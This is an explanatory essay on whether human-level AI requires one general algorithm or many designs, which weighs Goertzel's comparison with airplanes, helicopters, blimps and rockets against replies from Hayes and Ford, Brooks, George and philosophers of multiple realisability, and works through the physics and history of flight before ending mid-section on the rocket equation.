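# One general algorithm or many architectures: the argument from flying machines about human-level AI

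## What is in dispute: one algorithm, one principle or many designs

Human-level AI is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Researchers disagree about whether building it depends on finding a single right method, or "golden algorithm". Some, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, think it doesn't, and compare the problem to flight, which airplanes, helicopters, balloons and rockets achieve by very different means. Others reply that all of these machines obey the same physical laws, and that AI likewise needs a unifying principle of cognition.

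AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, describes the field as swinging between general and specialised methods. In the 1960s and 1970s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general-purpose methods. In the 1980s, expert systems, programs into which engineers wrote specialist knowledge by hand, easily beat these general methods. In the 2010s, large datasets and faster processors let deep learning, a general-purpose method, overtake the hand-tuned programs.

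Part of the reason for the early defeat was that a method can be completely general in principle and still be useless on any existing computer. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, from the 1950s, treated every problem as a search in which it proposed a solution, checked it and tried another. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun explains that for most interesting problems the number of candidates grows far too fast. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare; with 20 cities there are about 60 million billion.

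*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) sets out two opposing hunches. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, guessed that building a human-level machine might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the breakthroughs in ideas coming before the big project. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby saw the human mind as more of a Swiss army knife, a set of special-purpose tools that evolution accumulated gradually. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page about the dispute's role in AI safety, lists "one algorithm", "simple core algorithm" and "lumpy AI progress" as other names for it. These terms differ in meaning, since a very short algorithm could still take a century of small steps to find.

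### Networks, training and symbols

Most of the argument now concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a simple step such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes on the result.

Training is the process that sets the weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures the error L of its output, works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

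w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. This procedure is gradient descent, and training repeats it over an enormous number of examples.

The transformer, a network architecture from 2017, underlies most large language models, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Its characteristic component, self-attention, compares the pieces of the input with one another, so that a nearby "river" can change how the network represents "bank". Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. A chess program may get no reward signal until the game is over, and the training procedure then has to determine which earlier moves contributed to the result.

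In symbolic AI, people write knowledge as explicit statements and rules for a program to reason over. The team behind one such project, Cyc, expected to encode at least a million facts about everyday life, according to Pei Wang's online survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated).

### Principle, algorithm and architecture

An algorithm is a definite procedure, and in this dispute the word mainly means the procedure by which a system learns. An architecture is how a system's parts are arranged and how information flows between them. A principle is a general law that explains why any working design works, as aerodynamics does for wings.

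Two networks that recognise cats in photographs can have different architectures but share one learning algorithm. A convolutional network slides one small grid of weights across the whole image, so it can detect a pointed ear anywhere. A transformer cuts the image into patches and uses information from every patch to process each one. An engineer can train both with the gradient-descent rule above. A principle would explain why both trained networks recognise cats in photographs that were not in the training data, which neither the architecture nor the algorithm explains.

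Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, propose two principles. The first, sparse compositionality, is that the functions worth learning, in vision, movement or language, consist of small reusable parts, each with only a few inputs. The second, genericity, which they admit is more of a conjecture, is that real learning problems contain simple signals strong enough for gradient descent to follow. They compare AI today to the study of electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, because people can build useful AI systems but have no theory of them.

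A difficulty with sparse compositionality as a principle of *intelligence* is that it isn't specific to intelligence. Poggio and Gabrieli derive it from efficient computability, so it holds for any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, including those in payroll software. They would answer that it is still useful because it picks out deep networks as the right family of functions to fit. That may be so, but a principle that applies equally to payroll software and thinking would still leave most of the engineering of an intelligent machine undone.

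Many explanations fit any finite set of examples equally well, and an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of them over others. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) lists the biases that come with common architectures. Convolution, for instance, builds in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across the image.

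An engineer can also get the same bias in several ways, which makes "different designs" hard to count. Goyal and Bengio describe three ways to make a network give the same answer wherever the cat sits in the picture: use convolutions, average the network's answers over shifted copies of the picture, or add shifted copies to the training set. Convolution changes the architecture while adding training copies changes only the data, so two systems with quite different architectures can have much the same biases. Goyal and Bengio treat built-in structure as "training data in disguise" and note that more data can make up for a weaker bias.

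### Three separate questions

People on both sides tend to run together three questions:

- *Routes.* Would several quite different designs each suffice for human-level AI?
- *Parts.* Must one system contain many parts that work by different methods?
- *Principle.* Do all working designs share a principle?

Many designs could reach human-level AI and still share one principle, so the multiple-routes and unifying-principle views are compatible. The single-algorithm view, that one general learning procedure will produce human-level AI, is also compatible with many routes, because one procedure can be sufficient without being the only one that is. It conflicts with the multiple-routes view only if someone adds that nothing else would work.

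The number of designs that could reach human-level AI also doesn't determine how many specialised parts a design needs. A uniform network might work, and so might a hybrid of logic and search. Or perhaps only one design works, and it has many specialised parts.

A mind with many different parts could still work by a single principle. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, thought that intelligence comes from a society of many different simple processes and "not from any single, perfect principle". Michael Nielsen disputes the inference from many parts to many principles in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, a textbook appendix that LibreTexts republishes. He argues that comets, planets and stars move in very different ways but all obey one law of gravitation, and that the brain's many regions might likewise turn out to be products of common principles. The analogy does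 not prove that they are, and Nielsen does not claim it does. He calls his own leaning towards a simple algorithm a prejudice, and defends it mainly on the ground that optimists discover more.

One can say yes to all three, as Goertzel (2017) roughly does in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*. On routes, Goertzel holds that humanlike minds are a small fraction of all possible generally intelligent systems, and expects the paper's ideas to apply to a broad variety of designs. On parts, Goertzel claims that a general intelligence must have different mechanisms for creating different kinds of knowledge: facts, sensations and episodes, goals, and what to attend to. The principle Goertzel proposes is "cognitive synergy", which means that these mechanisms must connect so that when one gets stuck, typically because it faces too many combinations to try, the others can help it.

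Cognitive synergy is a proposal, and the 2017 paper presents its formal version as a step towards theorems about general intelligence that had yet to be proved. The claim that general intelligence needs many parts is also conditional. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel limits it to systems with feasible computing resources and to the kinds of goals and environments that people deal with. Someone who expects much more computing power could therefore accept his argument and still doubt that many parts will be needed.

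Some researchers combine these views in other ways. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, want a mathematical theory of cognition first. They accept that it may depart from the mechanisms of the human mind, as long as it is enough to produce thinking, memory and other functions. But they hope that these functions will emerge spontaneously, without an architecture that people design, so they disagree with Goertzel on the question of parts. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that general intelligence has to satisfy several requirements at once, none of which reduces to the others, so its position on principle is not a plain yes or no.

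| Position | Several designs suffice? | Many different parts needed? | Shared principle? | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many designs, all with cooperating parts | Yes | Yes, with limited computing power | Yes, cognitive synergy | Goertzel |
| First principles, with functions that emerge | Yes, by implication | No | Yes | Yang and colleagues |
| Common laws behind brains and machines | Yes, by implication | Left open | Yes, probably two | Poggio and Gabrieli |
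| One simple algorithm | Left open | No fundamentally different ones | Yes | Nielsen |
| Diversity all the way down | Left open | Yes | No | Minsky |
| Several irreducible requirements | Left open | Left open | Several, not one | *What General Intelligence Requires* |

### What counts as human-level AI

The goal is also in dispute. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists eight families of definition from a 2023 survey by Google DeepMind. They include the Turing test (a machine that can convincingly act like a person), consciousness, the ability to learn new tasks, and economically valuable work. LeCun dislikes the term AGI, the more common name for the goal. He says that people use it to mean a system with all the capabilities of humans, and that human intelligence is not general, because a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess.

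François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill at a given task, and the score is then little evidence of how the system would cope with something new. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robotics and related fields, sets a different requirement, which is reliable action in the physical world. A system that could prove theorems and run a company's accounts but could not guide a robot through an unfamiliar kitchen would not meet it.

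Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that researchers don't need to define intelligence. The Wright brothers, he argues, never had to define flying, and anyone could see that their machines were getting better. Vastola finds this reasonable as far as progress goes, but still wants a working definition and prefers to treat intelligence as a matter of degree.

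The definition of intelligence matters here because some definitions settle the dispute in advance. Wang sorts projects by what they try to reproduce of human intelligence: the brain's structure, people's behaviour, their capability at solving problems, their cognitive functions, or a principle of rationality. Requiring the brain's structure rules out most approaches before any evidence is considered, and defining intelligence as conformity to a rational principle assumes that there is such a principle. Wang also warns that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others, so some disagreements about methods are probably disagreements about goals. Defining intelligence by the range of intellectual work a system can do leaves all three questions open, but it also admits systems whose skill came from sheer volume of data, which Chollet would rate lower.

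### What different kinds of evidence could show

A single working human-level system would show that its design suffices, but even ten more like it would not show that the design is necessary, since there are always designs that nobody has tried. A claim that human-level AI must be built a certain way needs a theorem or a well-supported law behind it, and one counterexample would refute it.

The history and physics of flight can show that, in at least one technology, many designs work under the same physical laws. Whether thinking is like flying in this respect needs separate support. Mathematics can rule things out, which examples cannot do, but a proof about every conceivable problem, or about a machine with unlimited time, may have little bearing on real computers working on real-world problems. Brains are the one undisputed case of human-level intelligence, so they can show what one successful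 route contains. Distantly related clever animals can show whether evolution found complex learning more than once.

The record of AI research programmes is harder to interpret, because a method that failed in 1985 may only have lacked computing power. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by giving different architectures the same computing budget, but their results strictly hold only for the sizes and tasks tested. Comparisons of the insides of trained networks bear on the question of principle. If dissimilar networks arrive at similar internal representations, something common must be shaping them, but that could be a law of learning or simply the same training data. The make-up of AI systems in use shows which parts their builders found worth including, but not whether those parts are indispensable. Surveys of experts show what informed people expect, but a respondent who says that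 current methods are not enough may be answering any of the three questions.

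## The argument from flying machines and the replies to it

Goertzel made the comparison with flight in 2018, when he suggested that there may be many viable paths to general intelligence. As a step-by-step argument, this becomes:

1. Airplanes, helicopters, blimps and rockets all fly, and they do so by different mechanisms.
2. Intelligence resembles flight in having several mechanisms that would each be sufficient.
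3. Several quite different designs could therefore each produce human-level AI.
4. Researchers therefore don't have to find one right algorithm to produce it.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which comes close to restating the conclusion, since anyone who doubts that several designs would suffice will also doubt that intelligence resembles flight in this respect. The flying machines in premise 1 make premise 2 more plausible but don't establish it. Goertzel claims that there *may* be many paths, which is about as much as these examples can support.

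The number of mechanisms that work also depends on how demanding the task is. A balloon, a wing, a rotor or a rocket can lift a person off the ground. Blimps and helicopters are too slow to cross the Atlantic overnight, and only rockets have ever put anything into orbit. The argument holds only if human-level intelligence is more like getting off the ground than like reaching orbit, and facts about flying machines can't show which it is.

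Goertzel doesn't think that every route works. In an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072* (2022), he described three viable ones, including a detailed simulation of the brain and a system that uses the best algorithm for each of the mind's functions. He did not include deep neural networks on their own. He thought that they stored enormous numbers of surface patterns without forming the abstractions needed in unfamiliar situations, so they could only be a useful component. As an example, he described a language model of the period that was given the problem of getting a big table through a small door. It suggested a table saw, apparently interpreting the term as a saw for cutting up tables.

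In the same interview, Goertzel, who also believes in a shared principle, said he was looking for one abstract algorithm that would include his own system's various methods as special cases.

### Planes do not flap their wings

People have long used flying machines to make a weaker point, that AI need not copy the brain, since airplanes fly without flapping. A single airplane proves that flapping is unnecessary. Goertzel's argument also needs the blimp and the rocket, because it requires more than one way for a machine to fly.

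In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford used flying machines to argue against the Turing test. They thought that building a machine to convince a judge it was a person was like gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane. Early designers of flying machines did add beaks and flapping wings, which Hayes and Ford thought was reasonable at the time because nobody knew which features of a bird kept it up. In their account, progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on lift, stability and power as separate problems. A Turing test for flight would require a machine that an observer couldn't distinguish from a bird in the air, and they doubted that any airplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea.

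Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, updates the point with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both outperform people at their tasks by methods unlike human thought. They show that copying people is unnecessary for playing Go and predicting protein shapes, but extending that conclusion to everything people can do requires a further step.

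Some neuroscientists reject even the weaker point. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which argues for closer ties between neuroscience and AI, gives two reasons why the refrain "Engineers don't study birds to build better planes" fails. The first is that pioneers of aviation did study birds, and some engineers still do. That is true, but it shows only that studying birds was useful. The second, more serious reason is that aeronautical engineers do not aim at "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers do aim at human-level intelligence. A machine meant to match a natural example may need to have more in common with it than a machine that is not.

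The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that airplanes fly faster and farther than birds but still can't take a person from the ground to a perch in a tall tree, and he remarks that "a little more bird would not be all bad". He nevertheless accepts that a human-level machine may not need to work much like a human. This seems right, because the target specifies only what the machine must be able to do. But the longer the list of abilities, the fewer methods are likely to produce all of them.

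### One set of laws for every wing

Hayes and Ford supplied the obvious reply to Goertzel's 2018 remark long before he made it. They think computer science does for the study of minds what aerodynamics does for flight, and aerodynamics applies equally to a metal wing and a feathered one. In the abstract of a later talk, posted by Auburn University, Ford says laws of thought apply in the same way to reasoning by any agent, whether a human, a machine or the two working together.

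Goertzel can accept all of this, because a shared law is compatible with many routes. The reply is an objection only if researchers must know the law before they can build anything that works, and the history that Hayes and Ford tell suggests they don't have to. In their account, nobody could have got the idea of the airfoil, the wing shape on which most flight depends, from real bird wings, which are too complex and flexible. Experimenters discovered it with artificial flyers, and only then could people recognise a gull's wing as an airfoil.

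The reply also has a gap, because the laws that hold for every wing do not cover every flying machine. They cover birds, airplanes and helicopters, whose rotor blades are rotating wings. But a blimp floats because it weighs less than the air it displaces, and a rocket works best in a vacuum. Newton's laws of motion cover all these machines, but they also cover objects that cannot fly. Laws that cover a wider range of machines give an engineer less guidance on how to build one.

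As a theory of thought comparable to aerodynamics, computation has the same weakness as Poggio and Gabrieli's sparse compositionality. Both also apply to payroll software, which doesn't think. An aeronautical engineer can calculate roughly how much weight a wing will lift from its shape and speed, but Hayes and Ford name no law of computation that would let an AI engineer calculate whether a design will think.

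A supporter of neural networks can also use the comparison to argue that today's AI is closer to the bird than to the blimp. An airplane has no feathers and doesn't flap, but its wings do the same job as a bird's. On this view, the web of adjustable connections that brains and artificial networks share is like the wing, while the layers, the silicon and perhaps even the training procedure are incidental, like feathers. Programs with hand-written rules, such as the older chess programs, would be the blimps. If that is right, brains and neural networks are two examples of the same route to intelligence.

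It is hard to know which features of a network matter as the wing does in flight. Feathers and flapping once looked essential to flight, until experiments and a theory of lift showed that the airfoil mattered more. No comparable theory explains why networks work, so the claim that connections are essential and layers are not is still a guess.

### Catapults, Moon rockets and human values

In *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), Dileep George, then at the AI company Vicarious, doubts that success at a task amounts to flight. He describes a researcher who takes no inspiration from birds, writes down a numerical goal for flight and ends up with a catapult. A catapult sends things through the air and is sometimes the better tool, but it is not a flying machine.

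He criticized a deep-learning program that played the video game Breakout at what its developers called human level. George and his colleagues found that even changing the brightness of the picture made the program play far worse, which would not happen to a person. He proposed that researchers reserve the phrase "human-level" for tests of three abilities: learning from few examples, coping with data unlike the training data, and handling new questions or tasks.

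The catapult is a good objection to narrow tests, but it doesn't settle how many routes there are. If flying means staying up under control, a stone from a catapult doesn't fly, but airplanes, helicopters and blimps still do. That definition might exclude the rocket on Goertzel's list, because many rockets burn their fuel within minutes and then coast much as a stone does.

The objection judged deep learning as it stood in 2017. Large language models can now pick up a task from a few examples in a user's request, with no change to their weights, and people constantly give them questions and tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. They therefore have, to a large extent, two of George's three abilities. But they learn from far more text than anyone could read. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) notes that neural networks need many orders of magnitude more data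 than people do, and that they often fail to make the errors that people make while learning. It concludes that networks and people work by quite distinct mechanisms, like jets and birds. That difference is a defect to a linguist who wants a model of the human mind, but someone who holds the multiple-routes view would expect it.

George also suggests that the many tasks people can do may have an underlying similarity, and that evolution may have found a set of inductive biases that suits them. If he is right, any machine that learned as quickly as a person would have to make similar assumptions about the world, whatever it was made of. The similarities between different routes to human-level AI would then come partly from the world the machines had to learn about.

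In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, Brooks uses flight to argue for pessimism about human-level AI. He compares the early decades of AI to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected deep learning to change the world, as airplanes did. But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon, which no improvement to airplanes can reach. Getting there takes rockets, which use "a different set of principles, equations, and methodologies".

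Brooks adds that we don't know how deep our gravity well is. For a planet of fixed density ρ, the gravity at the surface is proportional to the radius R:

g = (4/3)πGρR

Brooks thinks that today's chemical rockets probably couldn't get people into orbit if Earth were twice as wide. At the same density, gravity would be twice as strong and the speed needed for a low orbit would double. Because a rocket's mass grows exponentially with the speed it has to reach, a launcher that now weighs 20 times as much as its payload would have to weigh something like 400 times as much as its payload. Two hundred years ago nobody knew enough about chemistry and gravity to say whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon, and in Brooks's view nobody today knows enough to say how hard human-level intelligence will be.

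Brooks says he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works", so the analogy explains his view without adding evidence for it. Airplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings and engines need air, and the air runs out. Brooks doesn't identify a comparable limit for neural networks, which the analogy needs.

A reader who commented on Brooks's essay added that between present AI and human-level AI there are many useful systems from which we could learn something about minds, whereas between the Earth and the Moon there is only empty space. The reader preferred to compare AI to the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought impossible without a vital force and which chemists mastered gradually.

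Brooks predicted that AI's basic architecture would not reach human-level intelligence even after another hundred years of improvement. In the few years since, deep networks, which belong to the family of methods he compared to airplanes, have learned to hold long conversations, write working software and prove new theorems. He could answer that a plane also gets a little nearer to the Moon when it climbs higher, but these are large gains in intellectual work, which is what human-level AI means here. His scepticism has held up better for physical work. *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* (The Information, 2026) reports that AI-powered robots still struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables.

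Banerjee, who mostly defends the comparison with flight, also warns that it may be misleading. The constraints on flight are physical laws that we understand well, whereas intelligence has more to do with goals, values and contexts. People want AI systems to be safe, understandable and fair as well as effective.

If the warning is about what people want, it affects which routes are worth taking more than how many exist. Airlines want safe, quiet airplanes, but an unsafe, noisy airplane can still fly. The warning has more force if it is about what intelligence *is*. If a system counted as intelligent only when it understood human purposes and acted well on them, some designs that solved every technical problem would not qualify, and those that did might have to be more like us. Banerjee remains a pluralist and favours hybrids of human-like and machine-like methods.

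### When two designs count as different

The number of routes depends on how one counts them. Philosophers of mind have discussed a version of this problem since the 1960s as multiple realisability, the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out its history. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but they are very unlikely to share a single physical state whenever they feel it. If pain can occur with several kinds of physical state, it can't be identical to any one of them.

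In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument from pain to whole sciences. To restate a law of psychology in physical terms, one would have to replace each mental state with a long list of unrelated physical states joined by "or". Fodor thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that such a list would appear in any real law of physics, and concluded that psychology cannot be reduced to physics in this way.

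Memory is a common example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, humans have memories because of the hippocampus and bees because of structures called mushroom bodies, and silicon chips might one day support memory too. The encyclopedia describes Putnam and Fodor's anti-reductionist conclusion as still the mainstream view among philosophers.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro are its best-known recent critics. They complain, in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), that nobody had spelled out what a genuine case would require. By their test, two things are different realisations of a kind if they meet four conditions:

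- One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another system puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second system are among those that unite them in the first.
- The differences go beyond the ordinary variation found within a kind.

Digital and analogue watches pass because both keep time, but by different mechanisms. Two analogue watches with minute hands of different lengths fail because that difference is too small. An hourglass also fails because it is too unlike a watch to belong to the same kind.

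An airplane and a blimp clearly pass this test, because the way each stays up both makes it a flying machine and distinguishes it from the other. A wooden airplane and an aluminium one fail. The airplane and the helicopter are harder to judge. A mechanic would put them in different classes, but someone who sorted machines by their source of lift would class both as winged. Goertzel's four machines therefore use either four mechanisms or three, depending on the classification.

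The same doubt applies to AI designs. Someone who thinks gradient descent is what makes neural networks work may think a convolutional network and a transformer differ no more than the wooden airplane and the aluminium one.

In 2000 Shapiro turned this into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. If two devices share the features that matter to their function, they aren't really different realisations. If they don't, few laws will be true of both, and those few will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can be used to catch mice. This is a problem for anyone who wants both many routes and a unifying principle, because the more a principle explains about how every design works, the weaker the case for calling the designs different.

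A principle of intelligence could perhaps be like the laws of thermodynamics, abstract enough to cover very different mechanisms but still specific enough for an engineer to work out what each can and can't do. Temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum with no molecules in it can have a temperature. The laws of thermodynamics apply to all three.

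How different two systems seem also depends on how finely they are described. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale observed in 1999 that people who argue for multiple realisability tend to describe minds coarsely and brains in detail. Described this way, an octopus and a human share "pain" or "vision" but have different brains. Much of the contrast disappears if minds and brains are described at the same level of detail. People who compare AI systems can easily make the same mistake by saying that two systems "understand language" and then listing every difference in their architectures.

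The claim that there are several routes to an ability is also true only if the resulting systems do the same thing, which is easy to take for granted. Baysan, in a *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, asks whether fish swim, if swimming is exactly what people do in water. A blimp can stay in one place for hours and a jet can't, so "flying" covers rather different abilities. Two AI systems with the same exam score may likewise differ in what they can do on the job.

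Polger and Shapiro argue that it begs the question to assume that a machine with a mind like ours would have parts that differ in relevant ways from a brain's. Levin (2016), in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, finds many of their criticisms of Putnam and Fodor decisive but is less convinced by this argument. She objects that if electronic circuits can count as relevantly like neurons, the standard of likeness is so loose that we might as well say brain and machine realise the same mind in different ways. Her objection also applies to the claim that all networks, whatever their material, are one kind of wing. Polger and Shapiro do allow that some mental abilities may well have several realisations.

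### What an argument by analogy can establish

An argument by analogy infers that two things that share some features also share another. It is strong when the shared features explain the additional one. People define both flight and human-level intelligence by what a system does, and leave open how it does it. Such a definition allows for several mechanisms but does not guarantee that more than one exists, as reaching orbit shows.

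Flight has many mechanisms because a machine needs only one thing to stay up, an average upward force equal to its weight, and there are several unrelated ways to produce that force. Nobody has shown that human-level thinking comes down to a single requirement like this. It may have many separate requirements that a design must meet at once, and nobody knows how many designs would meet them all.

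The comparison with flying machines can refute the general claim that a remarkable natural ability must have only one mechanism. It also gives researchers a reason to investigate unfashionable designs, and it gives anyone who insists on a single algorithm some reason to explain why thinking would allow fewer mechanisms than flight. It doesn't show how likely it is that a second route to human-level AI exists, or that a particular design is one.

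The timing also differs, because people counted the ways to fly after they had built the machines, whereas Goertzel's counts of the routes to general intelligence were forecasts. Goertzel (2007) counted two routes, copying the brain and using the methods of computer science. He suggested that computer science could quite possibly get there by 2020 and that brain emulation would take until about 2040. By 2022 he was counting three routes, and said that nobody in the field had yet reached the goal.

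Flying also has a clearer test of success than thinking. Onlookers can see whether a machine leaves the ground, stays up and lands where its pilot wants, and they can measure partial success in seconds or metres. Hayes and Ford point out that the Turing test has neither advantage. A machine passes if the judge can't tell it from a person, so it may pass only because the judge asked poor questions. A player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what they say will almost always fail, so the test can't measure gradual progress. It can also reward the wrong thing, as in one contest based on the test, where the winner sometimes made deliberate typing mistakes and corrected them at human speed.

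A long list of practical tasks would be a better test, but it wouldn't satisfy everyone. In the Jim Rutt Show interview, Goertzel allowed that a narrow system might be able to master any common human task with enough data and computing power. He still would not have called such a system generally intelligent, because to him generality means coping with situations that nobody has met a million times before. Others define general intelligence differently, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), reports that the meaning of "AGI" has slipped since the term appeared only in technical papers. Two people watching the same language model can therefore disagree about whether anyone has found even one route to general intelligence, so they also have no agreed way to tell whether someone has found a second.

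## What the physics and history of flight show

Blimps, airplanes, helicopters and rockets use very different amounts of energy to stay up. To compare them, suppose each supports 1,000 kg, a weight of 9,810 newtons, in air at sea level.

### Four ways to hold up a tonne

A balloon needs no power to stay up. Air pressure is slightly higher at its bottom than at its top, so the surrounding air pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the air it displaces. A cubic metre of air has a mass of 1.225 kg and a cubic metre of helium about 0.17 kg, so each cubic metre of helium can hold up a little over 1 kg. Lifting 1,000 kg, including the balloon's fabric, takes about 950 cubic metres of helium, or a sphere about 12 metres across.

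Wings, rotors and rockets all push mass downwards, and the mass pushes them upwards in return. If a machine takes mass at rest and throws down ṁ kilograms of it every second at speed v, the force T and the least power P that it needs are

T = ṁv

P = ½ṁv² = ½Tv

For a given force, the power is proportional to v, so the cheapest method is to push a lot of mass slowly.

A rocket carries all the mass it throws downward, so it has to throw a little mass very fast. To hold up its load with an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres per second, it burns about 3.3 kg of propellant every second, and the exhaust carries away about 15 megawatts. In five minutes it would burn a mass of propellant about equal to that load.

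A rotor pushes down the air around it, which it doesn't have to carry. For an ideal rotor that sweeps an area A in air of density ρ, the power needed to hover is

P = T^1.5 / √(2ρA)

A rotor 10 metres across, with an area of about 80 square metres, needs about 69 kilowatts, or about a two-hundredth of the rocket's power. It moves about 690 kg of air every second at only 14 metres per second.

A wing constantly meets fresh air as it moves forward, so it can push down even more air, even more gently. The airplane's engine has to overcome drag. In level flight, a 1,000-kilogram airplane with 15 times as much lift as drag has 654 newtons of drag, and overcoming it at 50 metres per second takes about 33 kilowatts.

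| Machine | Power to hold up 1,000 kg | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | None | Drifts with the wind unless it has an engine |
| Airplane | 33 kW | Can't stop in mid-air |
| Helicopter | 69 kW, with an ideal rotor | Slower than an airplane |
| Rocket | 15,000 kW | Soon runs out of propellant |

The four machines differ greatly in design, as Goertzel's argument requires, but a few laws explain them all. The machines use only two methods, floating and throwing mass downwards. The law for throwing mass covers both a rocket and a rotor, and a designer can work out from it that a wide, slow rotor will waste less power than a narrow, fast one. The law is therefore informative, although Shapiro worried that laws covering very different devices would be dull.

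The ranking in the table changes with the task. With typical airship drag, a streamlined gas bag of 950 cubic metres would need roughly 200 kilowatts to travel at the airplane's speed of 50 metres per second, about six times as much as the airplane needs.

### Whether theory or the machine came first

In November 1783 two men flew over Paris in a hot-air balloon made by the brothers Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier. Archimedes had worked out the law of buoyancy some 2,000 years earlier, but the Montgolfiers wrongly thought their balloons rose because burning straw and wool gave off a special light gas. Ten days later the physicist Jacques Charles went up in a hydrogen balloon he had designed knowing how little hydrogen weighs.

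Wings took much longer to develop. In 1799 the Englishman George Cayley sketched the layout that most airplanes still have, with a fixed, curved wing and a tail behind it. A bird's wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward. Cayley used a separate part for each, an idea that Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, calls revolutionary for its time.

The theory of air resistance available to Cayley wrongly made the force on a tilted surface proportional to the square of the sine of the angle. At six degrees, it predicted about 1 per cent of the force on a surface that meets the air head-on, but *On Aerial Navigation* (1809–10) reports that the French Academy had measured 40 per cent. Cayley rejected the theory as useless for his purpose. An inventor who trusted it would have thought wings had to be dozens of times larger than they do.

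George Cayley wrote in 1809 that the whole problem of flight was to make a surface support a weight by applying power to the resistance of air. That describes wings and rotors well, but it is too narrow because it leaves out balloons, which had already carried people for 26 years, and rockets. A list of what intelligence requires could be too narrow in the same way if its author considered only one kind of mind or machine.

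Cayley knew of more than one way to build a flying machine. In 1796 he made a toy helicopter from two corks, eight feathers and a whalebone bow, and it rose to the ceiling. He thought a larger version might be the best machine for going straight up, but he wanted speed, which he said "requires a different structure".

In Germany, Otto Lilienthal made the first systematic measurements of lift and drag on various wing shapes. He then made about 2,000 glides from hilltops, shifting his weight to keep his balance. Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, estimated that these glides added up to only about five hours in the air over five years. Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. Culick notes that one of his results contributed to Martin Kutta's first paper on the theory of the airfoil.

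Wilbur and Orville Wright began with Lilienthal's tables. Their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated from the tables, according to NASA, so they measured lift and drag themselves in a wind tunnel. With their own figures they designed the successful glider of 1902 and then the propellers of the airplane that made four short flights on 17 December 1903. The longest covered over 800 feet. By 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour.

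They did this without a proper theory of stability. Culick finds that neither the Wrights nor any other inventor of the time wrote down the equations for an aircraft's rotation. In 1904, when their airplane kept pitching up and down, the Wrights moved the engine back, which made the pitching worse. They then put up to 70 pounds of ballast at the front, which helped. The simple argument for why a forward centre of gravity makes an aircraft stable came more than 30 years later.

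With helicopters, by contrast, the theory came before the machines. The theory of the ideal rotor came from work on ship propellers in the 1860s, but machines that could barely hop appeared only in 1907. The first practical helicopters were Germany's Focke-Wulf Fw 61, which flew in 1936, and Igor Sikorsky's designs in the United States a few years later. One difficulty was that a rotor blade gets more lift while it sweeps forward than while it sweeps back, which tends to roll the aircraft over. Juan de la Cierva solved this in the early 1920s by hinging the blades, after several of his autogyros, aircraft with unpowered rotors, had failed to fly properly.

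Gunpowder rockets are centuries older than any theory of them. For spaceflight, though, theory came first. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's gain in speed, Δv, to its exhaust speed vₑ and its mass before and after it burns its fuel:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

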